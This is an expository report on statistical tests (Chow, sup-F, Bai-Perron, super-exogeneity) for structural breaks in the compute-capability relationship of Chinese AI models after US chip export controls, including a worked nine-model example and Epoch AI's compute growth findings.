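# Testing for structural breaks in the relationship between training compute and AI capability after chip export controls

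## The chip rules, the regression and what would count as a break

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Developers train large AI models on these chips, and a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, is a good predictor of its capability. The controls can therefore slow Chinese AI by leaving Chinese labs with less compute. They may also change how much capability a lab gets from the compute it still has, which is harder to detect. Statisticians test for this kind of change, called a structural break, by fitting a line that relates one quantity to another and checking whether the line's coefficients differ before and after some date.

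No published study seems to have tested for a structural break in the relationship between training compute and AI capability using the chip controls as the event. Studies of compute growth, regressions of benchmark scores on compute, and comparisons of Chinese labs with others come close, but they address other questions. Judging what they imply about the controls requires knowing which chips the rules covered and when, and what the regression coefficients mean.

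### The controls from 2022 to 2026

In the first rule, on October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed export controls on advanced computing chips, according to its follow-up rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS made the first rule enforceable before public comment closed, partly to prevent stockpiling, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a report by the US government's auditors, GAO. The rule tightened supply less than it first seemed to, because a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both of two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI training, kept the processing power, slowed the links between chips, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. BIS later said that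 the original controls had left China with chips whose training performance was very close to the cutting edge, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

BIS closed that gap with its update of October 17, 2023. The update restricted chips including the A800 and H800, according to a timeline by Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business news outlet. It also blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). The controls were now much tighter. Nvidia responded with another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which has fast links but performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 989 trillion for the unrestricted H100. The H800 and H20 are worse than the H100 in different ways,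 which matters for a break test. The H800 does arithmetic at full speed but may spend some of its time waiting for data, while the H20 has a much lower maximum speed.

The next package, issued on December 2, 2024, put a country-wide control on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Caixin Global reports that the package also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment. These measures tightened supply too, but they mainly affected China's own chipmakers, so any effect on training compute would appear only when the chips those firms would otherwise have produced would have become available.

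The US both tightened and loosened its chip export controls in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, but in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April and let them resume three months later. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes the resumption as a quiet reversal.

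A larger loosening followed in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, though it is not Nvidia's newest chip. In January 2026 BIS put the change into regulation with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. One of its conditions caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US users. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the change cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

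Much less changed in practice, because Beijing also restricted imports. In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries that August needed Chinese import licences, which Beijing granted case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By early November about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Prices also suggest that little changed. In mainland China an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan at the end of October, about three times its price a year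 earlier. If the looser rules had increased the supply reaching buyers, prices should have fallen, unless demand grew faster. On November 17 Nvidia said that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the previous quarter and had now stopped shipping them, but gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

The US tightened its controls again on November 19, 2026, when a rule on rented chips took effect. Until then, a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in data centres abroad even if it could not buy them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with Chinese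 headquarters or parents. An H200 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

As of December 2026, H200 sales to China are lawful under licence but at a standstill. McGuire expects Congress to pass further controls by the end of the year, including an 18-month bar on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. These rules don't determine how many chips Chinese labs actually have. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers had got computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling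 in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Senators pressed Huang for figures on the company at the centre of the affair but, according to McGuire, did not get them. For the first year of the controls, CSIS put the number of restricted chips already in China at 40,000 to 50,000.

A single before-and-after date doesn't fit this history well. Chinese labs could still buy nearly first-rate chips until October 2023, and models take months to train and release, so even a strong effect might not appear in released models until 2024. A variable that switches on in October 2022 and stays on would also count Beijing's 2026 import limits as American policy. Even an unchanged rule restricts buyers more each year, because the chips they can't buy keep improving. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a buyer limited to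 the best chip of 2022 would be about sevenfold behind by 2026. An effect that builds up this way looks more like a change in a trend's slope than a step, and a test designed to find steps can miss it.

### The regression and the two capability scores

The basic regression is a straight line through a scatter of models:

capability = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(training compute) + error

Each model is one data point. The slope *b* is the gain in capability that goes with ten times more compute, and the intercept *a* sets the height of the line. The error term covers everything else that makes measured capability differ between models with the same compute, including data, methods, luck and mistakes in measuring either quantity. Analysts use the logarithm of compute because compute varies over many orders of magnitude and each doubling tends to bring a similar gain in capability, whatever the starting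 point.

As written, *a* is the predicted capability of a model trained with a single operation, which is not useful. Measuring compute relative to a reference point such as 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit) makes *a* the predicted score of a model trained with that much compute.

The equation has no term for time, so it leaves out algorithmic progress. Methods and data improve everywhere, and a model from 2025 usually beats a 2022 model trained with the same compute. This progress raises the regression line every year, with or without chip controls, so we should expect a higher intercept after October 2022 than before. Evidence about the controls must be a departure from that upward trend.

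Capability scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks marked out of 100%. A straight line fits percentages poorly because they cannot exceed 100%, so many analysts convert a score *p* into its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 88% about 2. Going from 50% to 55% then adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, which seems reasonable because the second improvement halves the number of mistakes. On multiple-choice tests, analysts usually correct for guessing first. With four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average, so a raw 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%, with log-odds of −1.39. No transformation helps when nearly every model scores close to zero or close to full marks on a benchmark.

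The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) partly to get round that problem, by combining many benchmarks on a single scale. Its model assumes that the expected score of an AI model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and *k* a measure of how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Take a benchmark with difficulty 130 and *k* = 0.1. A model with capability 130 should score 50% on it, one with 140 should score 73%, and one with 150 should score 88%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from a large table of results. Two models that never took the same test still get comparable scores, so long as other models link their tests. The units are arbitrary. When it launched the index in 2025, Epoch fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet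 130 and GPT-5 150.

The two scores are closely related. Rearranging the formula gives *C* = *D* + (log-odds of the score)/*k*, so on a single benchmark ECI is the log-odds divided by *k* and shifted by *D*. With many benchmarks it is roughly an average of such figures, and less noisy than any one of them. Its main drawback here is that the data begin in January 2023, three months after the first rule. An ECI regression can therefore test for a break in October 2023 or later, but it has no "before" period for October 2022. Testing the first rule requires individual benchmarks that have scores for older models.

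### Input breaks, intercept shifts and slope shifts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 120 on an ECI-like scale and that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points.

Suppose a lab at 10²⁴ FLOP has been quadrupling its compute every year, and the controls slow this to a doubling. After two years it trains with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10²⁵, and its model scores 126 instead of 132. The controls have lowered the lab's score by six points, but both scores lie on the old line. This is an input break, a change in the growth of compute. A test on the lab's compute figures should find it. A test on *a* and *b* should find no break, because the relationship between compute and score hasn't changed.

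An intercept shift moves the whole line up or down. If the lab learns to get three more points at any level of compute, it scores 123 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 133 at 10²⁵. On the old line, a three-point gain required 10^(3/10), or about two, times the compute, so this shift amounts to a compute multiplier of about two. A fall of three points would be equivalent to roughly halving the compute.

With a slope shift, the size of the effect depends on how much compute the lab uses. If the gain per tenfold increase in compute drops from 10 points to 8, the score at 10²⁴ FLOP is still 120, but at 10²⁵ it is 128 instead of 130, and at 10²⁶ it is 136 instead of 140. These shortfalls are equivalent to losing 37% of the compute at 10²⁵ and 60% at 10²⁶. Slow links between chips could plausibly cause a slope shift, because larger runs use more chips and more data has to pass between them.

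Slope shifts are easy to misread. If compute isn't measured relative to 10²⁴ FLOP, the intercept in this example rises from −120 to −72, although no model above 10²⁴ FLOP has improved. An input break can also look like a slope shift. If the true relationship is slightly curved, straight lines fitted separately to labs that stay at low compute and labs that scale up quickly will have different slopes, even though all the labs are on the same curve.

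### Why the line might move, and which way

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because the people whose decisions produced it will decide differently. The usual example is inflation. In older data, low unemployment went with high inflation, and some economists concluded that governments could accept more inflation to reduce unemployment. Once governments tolerated more inflation, workers and firms came to expect it and built it into wages, and the relationship no longer held.

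The same worry applies to *a* and *b*, which depend on what labs choose to do. A lab that cannot buy chips freely will often pay engineers to rewrite its software or clean its data where another lab would buy more chips. So it is risky to forecast a Chinese lab's results by putting its current, smaller amount of compute into the line fitted before the controls. Lucas's argument does not prove that *a* and *b* changed, though, or establish which way they would move. It also implies that labs' expectations matter as much as the dates of the controls. A three-month halt in H20 sales may not change anyone's research plans, while a lab that expects years of scarcity may change how it designs models before any shipments stop.

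Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery argued in January 2025 that limits on its chips had forced the Chinese lab DeepSeek to become more efficient. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on H800s, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by common estimates, and Thompson argued that many of its design choices made sense only as ways of coping with that chip's slow links. If he is right and other Chinese labs responded the same way, the intercept for Chinese labs should rise. It is less clear how far it should rise relative to the intercept for other labs, since DeepSeek published its methods and labs with unrestricted chips could copy them.

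DeepSeek's technical report also gives some support to the opposite prediction, that degraded chips waste compute and push the intercept down. It says that 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 handled only communication. Whether this kind of waste shows up in the regression depends on how the analyst measures compute. An analyst who counts the operations the model needed will record less compute from the same chips, and the line will stay where it was. One who multiplies chip-hours by the chip's rated speed and assumes normal efficiency will record too much compute, and the model will seem to fall below the line. A real loss of capability per operation would need another cause, such as a lab having too few chips to run the experiments that would have led it to better methods. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said something close to this in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet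 36Kr. He called the chip embargo the company's main problem and guessed that the best Chinese labs needed about four times the compute of the best foreign ones for the same result, which would be six points on the invented scale above. But he attributed the gap to model design, training and data, and it may well predate the controls.

Others expect the line to stay roughly where it was and the controls to work by reducing compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was roughly on the existing trend of falling costs and that more chips still produce more capability. McGuire measures the damage to US security by the number of diverted chips, which makes most sense if a chip is about as useful to a Chinese lab as to anyone else. BIS's remark about the first year of the controls also fits this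 view. If the permitted chips trained models almost as well as the best ones, the line should have moved little before October 2023.

Even if scarcity makes labs more efficient, that alone doesn't show that the controls backfired, as people who believe it does often say. The net effect on capability is the gain from efficiency minus the loss from having less compute. In the invented example, a lab that doubles its efficiency gains three points. If the controls have also left it with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had, it loses six points and ends up three points worse off, even though its intercept shows a clear upward break.

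## How break tests work, with a nine-model example

The oldest standard test for a structural break, which later tests build on, requires the analyst to fix the break date in advance. Chow (1960) developed it in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* to check whether new observations belong to a regression estimated on earlier ones. For the chip controls, the earlier observations are AI models released before a rule, and the new ones are models released after it.

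### The Chow test, step by step

The test compares one line fitted to all the models with two separate lines, one fitted to the models released before the date and the other to those released after it. The residual sum of squares, or RSS, measures how badly a line fits. It is the sum of the squared gaps between each model's actual score and its score on the line.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, since in the worst case they could have the same slope and intercept. So a lower RSS proves nothing by itself. What matters is how large the improvement is for the number of extra coefficients, compared with the scatter that remains:

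F = [(RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / *q*] / [RSS of two lines / (*n* − 2*q*)]

Here *n* is the number of models and *q* is the number of coefficients in one line, which is two (an intercept and a slope). The RSS of two lines is the sum of the before and after RSS. The top of the fraction is the reduction in RSS per extra coefficient. The bottom estimates the variance of the error term, and its divisor is *n* − 2*q* because fitting the two lines uses 2*q* coefficients.

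Suppose there is no break, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance σ². The extra coefficients still fit some of the noise, and each one lowers the RSS by σ² on average. The numerator and denominator of F are then both about σ², so F should be about 1. The reduction in RSS divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with *q* degrees of freedom, and the RSS of the two lines divided by σ² follows an independent one with *n* − 2*q*. The unknown σ² cancels in the ratio, so F follows the F distribution, whose values are in any statistics package. The analyst rejects the single line if F is above the value that it would exceed only 5% of the time if there were no break.

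A single regression gives the same answer. Let *x* be log₁₀ of training compute measured from 10²⁴ FLOP, and let *A* be 1 for models released after the date and 0 for the rest:

capability = *a* + *b*·*x* + *c*·*A* + *d*·*A*·*x* + error

The coefficient *c* is the intercept shift at 10²⁴ FLOP and *d* is the slope shift. Testing whether both are zero gives exactly Chow's F. An analyst willing to assume that the slope stayed the same can drop *d* and test *c* alone, which takes less data. Students in the 1960s found Chow's paper hard, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chow Test*. The test became popular after Fisher (1970) showed that all of Chow's tests were ordinary F tests of this kind.

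Chow also covered the case where there are too few new observations to fit a second line. The analyst then fits a line to the old data alone and checks whether the new points lie further from it than expected, given how widely the old points scatter around it. With one new point, this means checking whether the point falls inside the line's prediction interval.

### Nine Chinese models and the rule of October 17, 2023

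The following calculation is this report's own and uses nine Chinese models, chosen for illustration, from Epoch AI's table of ECI scores. It applies the Chow test with the break date set at October 17, 2023, when BIS restricted the A800 and H800. Epoch marks its compute estimates for all nine models as "Confident".

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Epoch's interval for ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
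| **Before** | | | | |
| Baichuan2-13B | Sep 6, 2023 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 100.2 | 79.5–108.5 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Sep 20, 2023 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 92.3 | 76.7–103.6 |
| Qwen-7B | Sep 28, 2023 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 104.8 | 85.4–111.6 |
| Qwen-14B | Sep 28, 2023 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 111.8 | 99.6–118.0 |
| **After** | | | | |
| Yi-34B | Nov 2, 2023 | 6.1 × 10²³ | 117.3 | 108.2–122.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | Jun 7, 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 125.3 | 116.8–127.4 |
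| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 19, 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.3 | 122.1–131.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 26, 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 | 132.4–138.3 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 12, 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 140.4 | 137.4–142.5 |

Least squares gives these three lines:

| Models fitted | Score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Gain per tenfold compute | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 120.1 | 20.8 | 388 |
| Four before | 122.0 | 24.2 | 135 |
| Five after | 123.8 | 13.7 | 214 |

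Two lines have a combined RSS of 349, which is 39 lower than the RSS of one line. Dividing that improvement by the two extra coefficients gives 19.6. Dividing 349 by 5 (nine models minus four coefficients) gives 69.8. F is therefore 19.6/69.8, or about 0.28. The 5% critical value with 2 and 5 degrees of freedom is 5.79, so the result is far from significant. If there were no break, chance would produce a larger F about 77% of the time. With the same scatter around the two lines, F would reach the critical value only if the single line's RSS were about 1,160, three times its actual value.

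The estimate is too imprecise to show that the rule had no effect on the relationship. With the slope held the same in both periods, the intercept shifts up by 8.4 ECI points, with a standard error of 12.3 and a 95% confidence interval from −22 to +38 points. At the common slope of 15.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, that interval covers anything from a 26-fold loss of efficiency to a 330-fold gain.

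Power is the chance that a test finds an effect of a given size. For this test to have an 80% chance of detecting an intercept shift at the 5% level, the true shift would have to be about 41 points, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by around 500. No one on either side of the argument about export controls expects a shift that large. For comparison, Epoch's scores for the original GPT-4 and GPT-5 are only 24 points apart. A fourfold change in efficiency, the gap Liang Wenfeng guessed at between Chinese and foreign labs, would shift the intercept by about nine points in this example, and the test would miss it roughly nine times in ten.

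### Why the example has so little power

Another reason, besides the small sample, is that models with the same compute differ a lot in capability. Qwen-7B and Baichuan2-7B came out in the same month with almost the same compute, but their scores are 12.5 points apart. Both Qwen models lie above the "before" line and both Baichuan models lie below it, so the four early models are more like two independent observations, one for each lab, but the F test counts them as four.

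The larger problem is that the two groups' compute ranges don't overlap. The most compute-heavy model before the rule used 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the lightest one after it used 6.1 × 10²³. To compare the groups at the same compute, the regression has to extend a line across the gap, and any error in the slope becomes an error in the estimated shift. The formula for the standard error (SE) of the shift shows how much this costs:

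SE² = *s*² × [1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + (difference in average *x*)² / *S*]

where *s* is the typical size of a residual (7.7 points here), *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of models in the two groups, and *S* is the sum of squared deviations of *x* from its own group's average. In the example the first two terms add up to 0.45. The third is 2.05, because average compute (on the log scale) is about 18 times higher in the second group while compute varies much less within each group. With the same scatter and equal average compute in the two groups, the standard error would have been 5.2 points instead of 12.3.

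Adding a single model with the right compute and release date makes a big difference. Epoch's table also contains Yi-6B, which the Chinese lab 01.AI released on the same day as Yi-34B. It used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and scores 102.1, so it falls after the break date but inside the earlier group's compute range. Including it cuts the standard error from 12.3 to 6.9 points and the estimated shift from 8.4 to 3.3. The smallest shift the test could detect with 80% power drops from 41 points to about 23. That is still too large for the test to be useful, but the improvement suggests that a serious study should look for small models released after the controls as well as for more models in general. The example leaves out other Chinese models with both compute and scores in the table, including DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

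The lack of overlap also makes it hard to tell a change in slope from a slight curve in the relationship. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is 24 points in the early group and 14 in the later one, but the standard error of the difference is 27 points, so the difference could easily be noise.

More data would fix the test's low statistical power but would not make October 2023 a clean dividing line. Yi-34B came out 16 days after the rule, so its developer must have trained it before the rule existed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, the chips the rule was meant to stop. Any change in the relationship after October 2023 would also include the effect of algorithmic progress. Kimi K2 has the same estimated compute as Qwen2-72B but came out 13 months later and scores 15 points higher.

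### When the analyst chooses the date after seeing the data

The 5% critical value is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. Suppose someone plots capability against compute, notices that the points seem to jump in spring 2024, and runs a Chow test there. Choosing the date by eye has the same effect as testing every date, and even in data with no break, some dates will happen to divide the points well. If ten dates were tested, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm 40% of the time. In practice, the results are far from independent because neighbouring dates share most of their data. Finding the true figure takes simulation, but it is well above 5%.

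Even careful analysts can have this problem. Someone studying the chip controls can choose between rules in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and can then allow six, nine or twelve months for chips to run out and models to be trained, which gives nine defensible break dates. Using a date from the Federal Register protects against false alarms only if the analyst also chose the rule and the delay before looking at the data.

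In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt proposed using the largest test statistic over all the candidate dates. Applied to Chow's statistic, this is the sup-F test ("sup" is short for supremum, here the maximum). But nobody had a general way to calculate how large that maximum should be by chance. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked this out for a wide class of models. He explained that the usual theory fails because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break. If there is no break, there is no true date, and noise determines which date gives the maximum.

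With two coefficients free to change and a large sample, the correction raises the 5% critical value from about 3.0 for a date fixed in advance to about 5.9 for the largest F in a search. (The nine-model example had a threshold of 5.79 for a fixed date only because the sample was so small.) The critical value for a search also depends on which dates it includes. Analysts usually leave out the first and last 15% of the sample, because a line through a handful of points at either end can fit them almost perfectly by luck. Andrews reported in a 2003 corrigendum to the paper that the published values for eight coefficients had been too low, so that with this 15% trimming, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 8.4% of the time.

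*LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source package that still runs a Chow test at every eligible date and compares each result with the ordinary F distribution. The sup-F test was designed to correct this mistake. The package does require at least 20 observations for a Chow test, so it would not have run one on the nine-model example.

Even the corrected thresholds are unreliable for AI data because they assume that the spread of the explanatory variable and the variance of the errors stay stable over time. Training compute has grown enormously, so the first assumption fails. The second looks doubtful, because Epoch's intervals for the four early models in the example are 25 points wide on average, compared with 9 for the later five. Casini and Perron (2018), in their review *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, explain that a change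 in the explanatory variable alone distorts the test only mildly, while a change in the error variance can distort it badly. They point to versions of the tests that let the variance change separately, and a study of the controls should probably use one of them.

Gradual change can also produce a significant sup-F result. If the line rises a little every month, the best single split will still fit much better than no split, and the test will reject the hypothesis of no break. Algorithmic progress raises the line gradually in this way. Unless the regression includes a time trend or a comparison group, a search over AI models will tend to find a "break" somewhere in the middle of the sample, whatever governments did.

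### Several breaks, and breaks near the end of the data

The US tightened the controls in steps and then partly loosened them, so a test for one lasting change may be the wrong test. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) presents methods for several breaks at unknown dates. The procedure divides the sample into consecutive periods, fits a line in each, and chooses the dates that give the lowest total RSS. The model also lets some coefficients change while others stay fixed. For example, a study could hold the slope constant across all periods and look only for shifts in the intercept.

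Trying every combination soon becomes slow. With 100 models in order of release, there are about 157,000 ways to place three breaks. But those combinations reuse the same segments of consecutive models, and there are at most 5,050 of these. The algorithm in Bai and Perron's companion paper, *Computation and Analysis of Multiple Structural Change Models*, calculates the RSS for each segment once. It then finds the best combination by dynamic programming, which builds the best solution for a long stretch of data from the best solutions for shorter ones.

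Deciding how many breaks are real requires another test. One option is to start from zero and add breaks until the next one no longer improves the fit significantly. Casini and Perron warn that this often stops too early. A test for one break can have little chance of detecting two breaks that cancel out, so that the last period looks like the first. The controls could plausibly produce this pattern if chip scarcity lowered the line for Chinese labs after October 2023 and a later recovery in supply raised it again. Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which takes the largest statistic across possible break dates and numbers of breaks, up to a limit such as five. The analyst should count the breaks only if this test finds any. But five breaks in both slope and intercept would mean six lines and twelve coefficients, and few collections of Chinese models with reliable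 compute figures would be large enough to estimate that many.

The estimated date of a break can be imprecise even when the break is real. Casini and Perron report that, for small breaks, the usual confidence intervals contain the true date less often than they should, and that a more reliable alternative sometimes gives intervals as long as the whole sample. An interval of a year either side of October 2023 would include most of the events a researcher might want to distinguish.

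These searches are of little use for testing recent rules. If models were spread evenly from January 2023 to December 2026, leaving out 15% at each end would exclude breaks before about August 2023 and after about May 2026, so the search could not test for a break at the November 2026 rule on rented chips. *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) covers cases where very few observations, possibly only one, come after the suspected change. Chow's predictive test also works with few new points, but Andrews showed that it requires normally distributed, independent errors no matter how much earlier data there is. Averaging over many observations after the break would make the shape of the error distribution matter less, but three observations are too few for that.

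Andrews solved this by using the earlier data to set the critical value. *Tests for an end-of-sample bubble in financial time series* (Astill, Harvey and colleagues, 2017), which adapts the approach to look for price bubbles, describes calculating the statistic on the final observations and then on subsamples of the rest. Suppose that 60 Chinese models came before a rule and three came after it. The analyst measures how badly the line predicts the last three, then does the same for each of the 58 runs of three consecutive models among the earlier 60. If no more than two of those runs fit worse than the final three, the change is significant at the 5% level. The test doesn't assume any particular shape for the errors, but it does need plenty of earlier models with typical errors. The four in the example would be far too few. And if the last three models are unusual, the test can't show whether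 the change will last.

### Testing whether the relationship survived the policy

Failing to find a break is weak evidence that the compute-capability relationship is stable, as the nine models show. Also, if the controls never reduced anyone's compute, they didn't test Lucas's concern that a policy change can alter such a relationship. In that case, we can infer little from the relationship's stability about what would happen under a policy that did reduce compute.

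Econometricians call the property being tested super-exogeneity. Engle and Hendry (1990), in *Testing Super Exogeneity and Invariance in Regression Models*, proposed testing it with two equations, one describing how the input behaves over time and the other relating the outcome to the input. Hendry and Santos (2008), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, list the three conditions from this work. Applied to AI, the first is that the slope relating capability to compute is constant. The second is that this slope measures the effect of compute itself. This condition would fail if, for example, labs saved their largest training runs for designs that already looked exceptionally good, because the slope would then partly measure design quality. The third is that neither the slope nor the intercept changes when something alters how labs get their compute.

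An analyst would first model Chinese training compute over time and look for departures from its trend. Suppose compute fell to a third of its earlier trend in 2024 and stayed there. The analyst would then add an indicator for that period to the capability regression, alongside compute and an allowance for algorithmic progress. If the lower compute accounts for all of the lower capability, the indicator should add nothing. A coefficient close to zero, with a small standard error, would be good evidence that the relationship survived. A clearly positive or negative coefficient would mean that labs were getting more or less capability from each unit of compute than before. If the first step finds no departure in compute, the second can't show that the relationship survived.

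Hendry and Santos automated the first step so that the analyst doesn't need to know when the input changed. Their method adds a separate indicator for every observation and keeps the significant ones. It adds them in batches because there are too many to estimate at once. At a 1% significance level, it should keep about one indicator in a hundred by chance. The analyst then adds the remaining indicators to the second equation and uses an F test to check whether they matter.

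Their simulations also show that such tests can miss large changes in coefficients if the variables' long-run averages stay the same. In one, they changed every coefficient of a two-variable system three quarters of the way through the data, moving the intercepts by about 100 times the standard deviation of the errors, but kept the long-run averages the same. A Chow test at the 1% level detected the break less than 13% of the time. When they moved only the intercepts, by five standard deviations, the averages shifted and the test detected the break almost every time. For chip controls, this means that a lasting drop in compute relative to its trend would make a useful experiment, but a change that left average compute the same would help little. A slope shift that pivots around the average model, helping small models and hurting large ones, could also easily escape detection.

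A relationship that passes the test could still break under a different kind of change. Hendry and Santos note that no relationship can be invariant to every possible intervention. For example, Chinese labs might have coped well with the H800's slower links and still do badly if they lost access to foreign chips altogether. Hendry and Santos also cite earlier work claiming that super-exogeneity tests have fairly low power to detect the problem Lucas described, so a pass from a small sample is weak evidence of stability.

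The nine-model example fails at the first step. Average compute rose about 18-fold after October 2023, and the example doesn't show how much it would have risen without the rule. Estimating that requires a longer record of Chinese training compute, including the years before 2022.

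## Growth in Chinese training compute before and after 2022

In January 2025, Epoch AI searched data going back to 2018 for a break in the growth of Chinese training compute and found one in October 2021, a year before the first chip export controls. From then on, the compute used to train the largest Chinese language models grew by a factor of about 2.9 a year, compared with 4.8 elsewhere.

### Epoch's break search

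Epoch started with 2,361 AI models and dropped those without a release date or a compute figure. Of the remaining 2,233, it counted 485 as developed in China, meaning at least one developer was headquartered there, and 1,748 as developed elsewhere. (Epoch had inferred the compute of 11 models from their benchmark scores, which barely affected the results.) In each group, it kept the "rolling top ten", the models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It then kept only language and multimodal models, which left 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere.

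For each group, Epoch compared three descriptions of how compute grew: a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a line that bends once, and a line that jumps once and may also change slope. It tried every month as the break date, as long as at least ten models fell on each side. To decide when the extra flexibility was worth having, it used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which for a regression with normally distributed errors is

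BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln(*n*)

where *n* is the number of models and *k* the number of coefficients. The lowest value wins. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second adds a penalty for each coefficient. With 49 models the penalty is about 3.9, so one more coefficient has to cut the RSS by about 8% to be worth including. A bend adds two coefficients if the break date counts as one of them, and must cut the RSS by about 15%.

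Epoch made an exception for near-ties. If two descriptions were less than 2 BIC points apart, it used cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the data at a time and checks how well a line fitted to the rest predicts it. If that was also close, Epoch took the description with fewer coefficients. The exception changed the result for both groups:

| | Developed in China | Developed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
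| Epoch's chosen trend | Bend in October 2021, then 2.9× a year | No break, 4.8× a year |
| Lowest BIC, ignoring the exception | Jump in April 2021, then 3.5× a year | Break in December 2019, then 4.3× a year |
| Largest model only, since late 2021 | 3.1× a year | 4.2× a year |

The April 2021 version must have been within 2 BIC points of the October one, or the exception would not have applied. A difference that small means odds of less than three to one, so the data barely favour one date over the other. Both dates come before the first export control rule. In every version, Chinese compute grows more slowly than compute elsewhere, and over three years this would widen the gap between them by a factor of 1.9 to 4.5, depending on the version.

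Epoch also resampled its models 1,000 times (bootstrapping) and repeated the whole search each time, so its 90% confidence intervals account for uncertainty about the break date as well as the slopes. But choosing a break by BIC is not a significance test with a known false-positive rate, and, as with the sup-F test, a gradual change could have produced the break.

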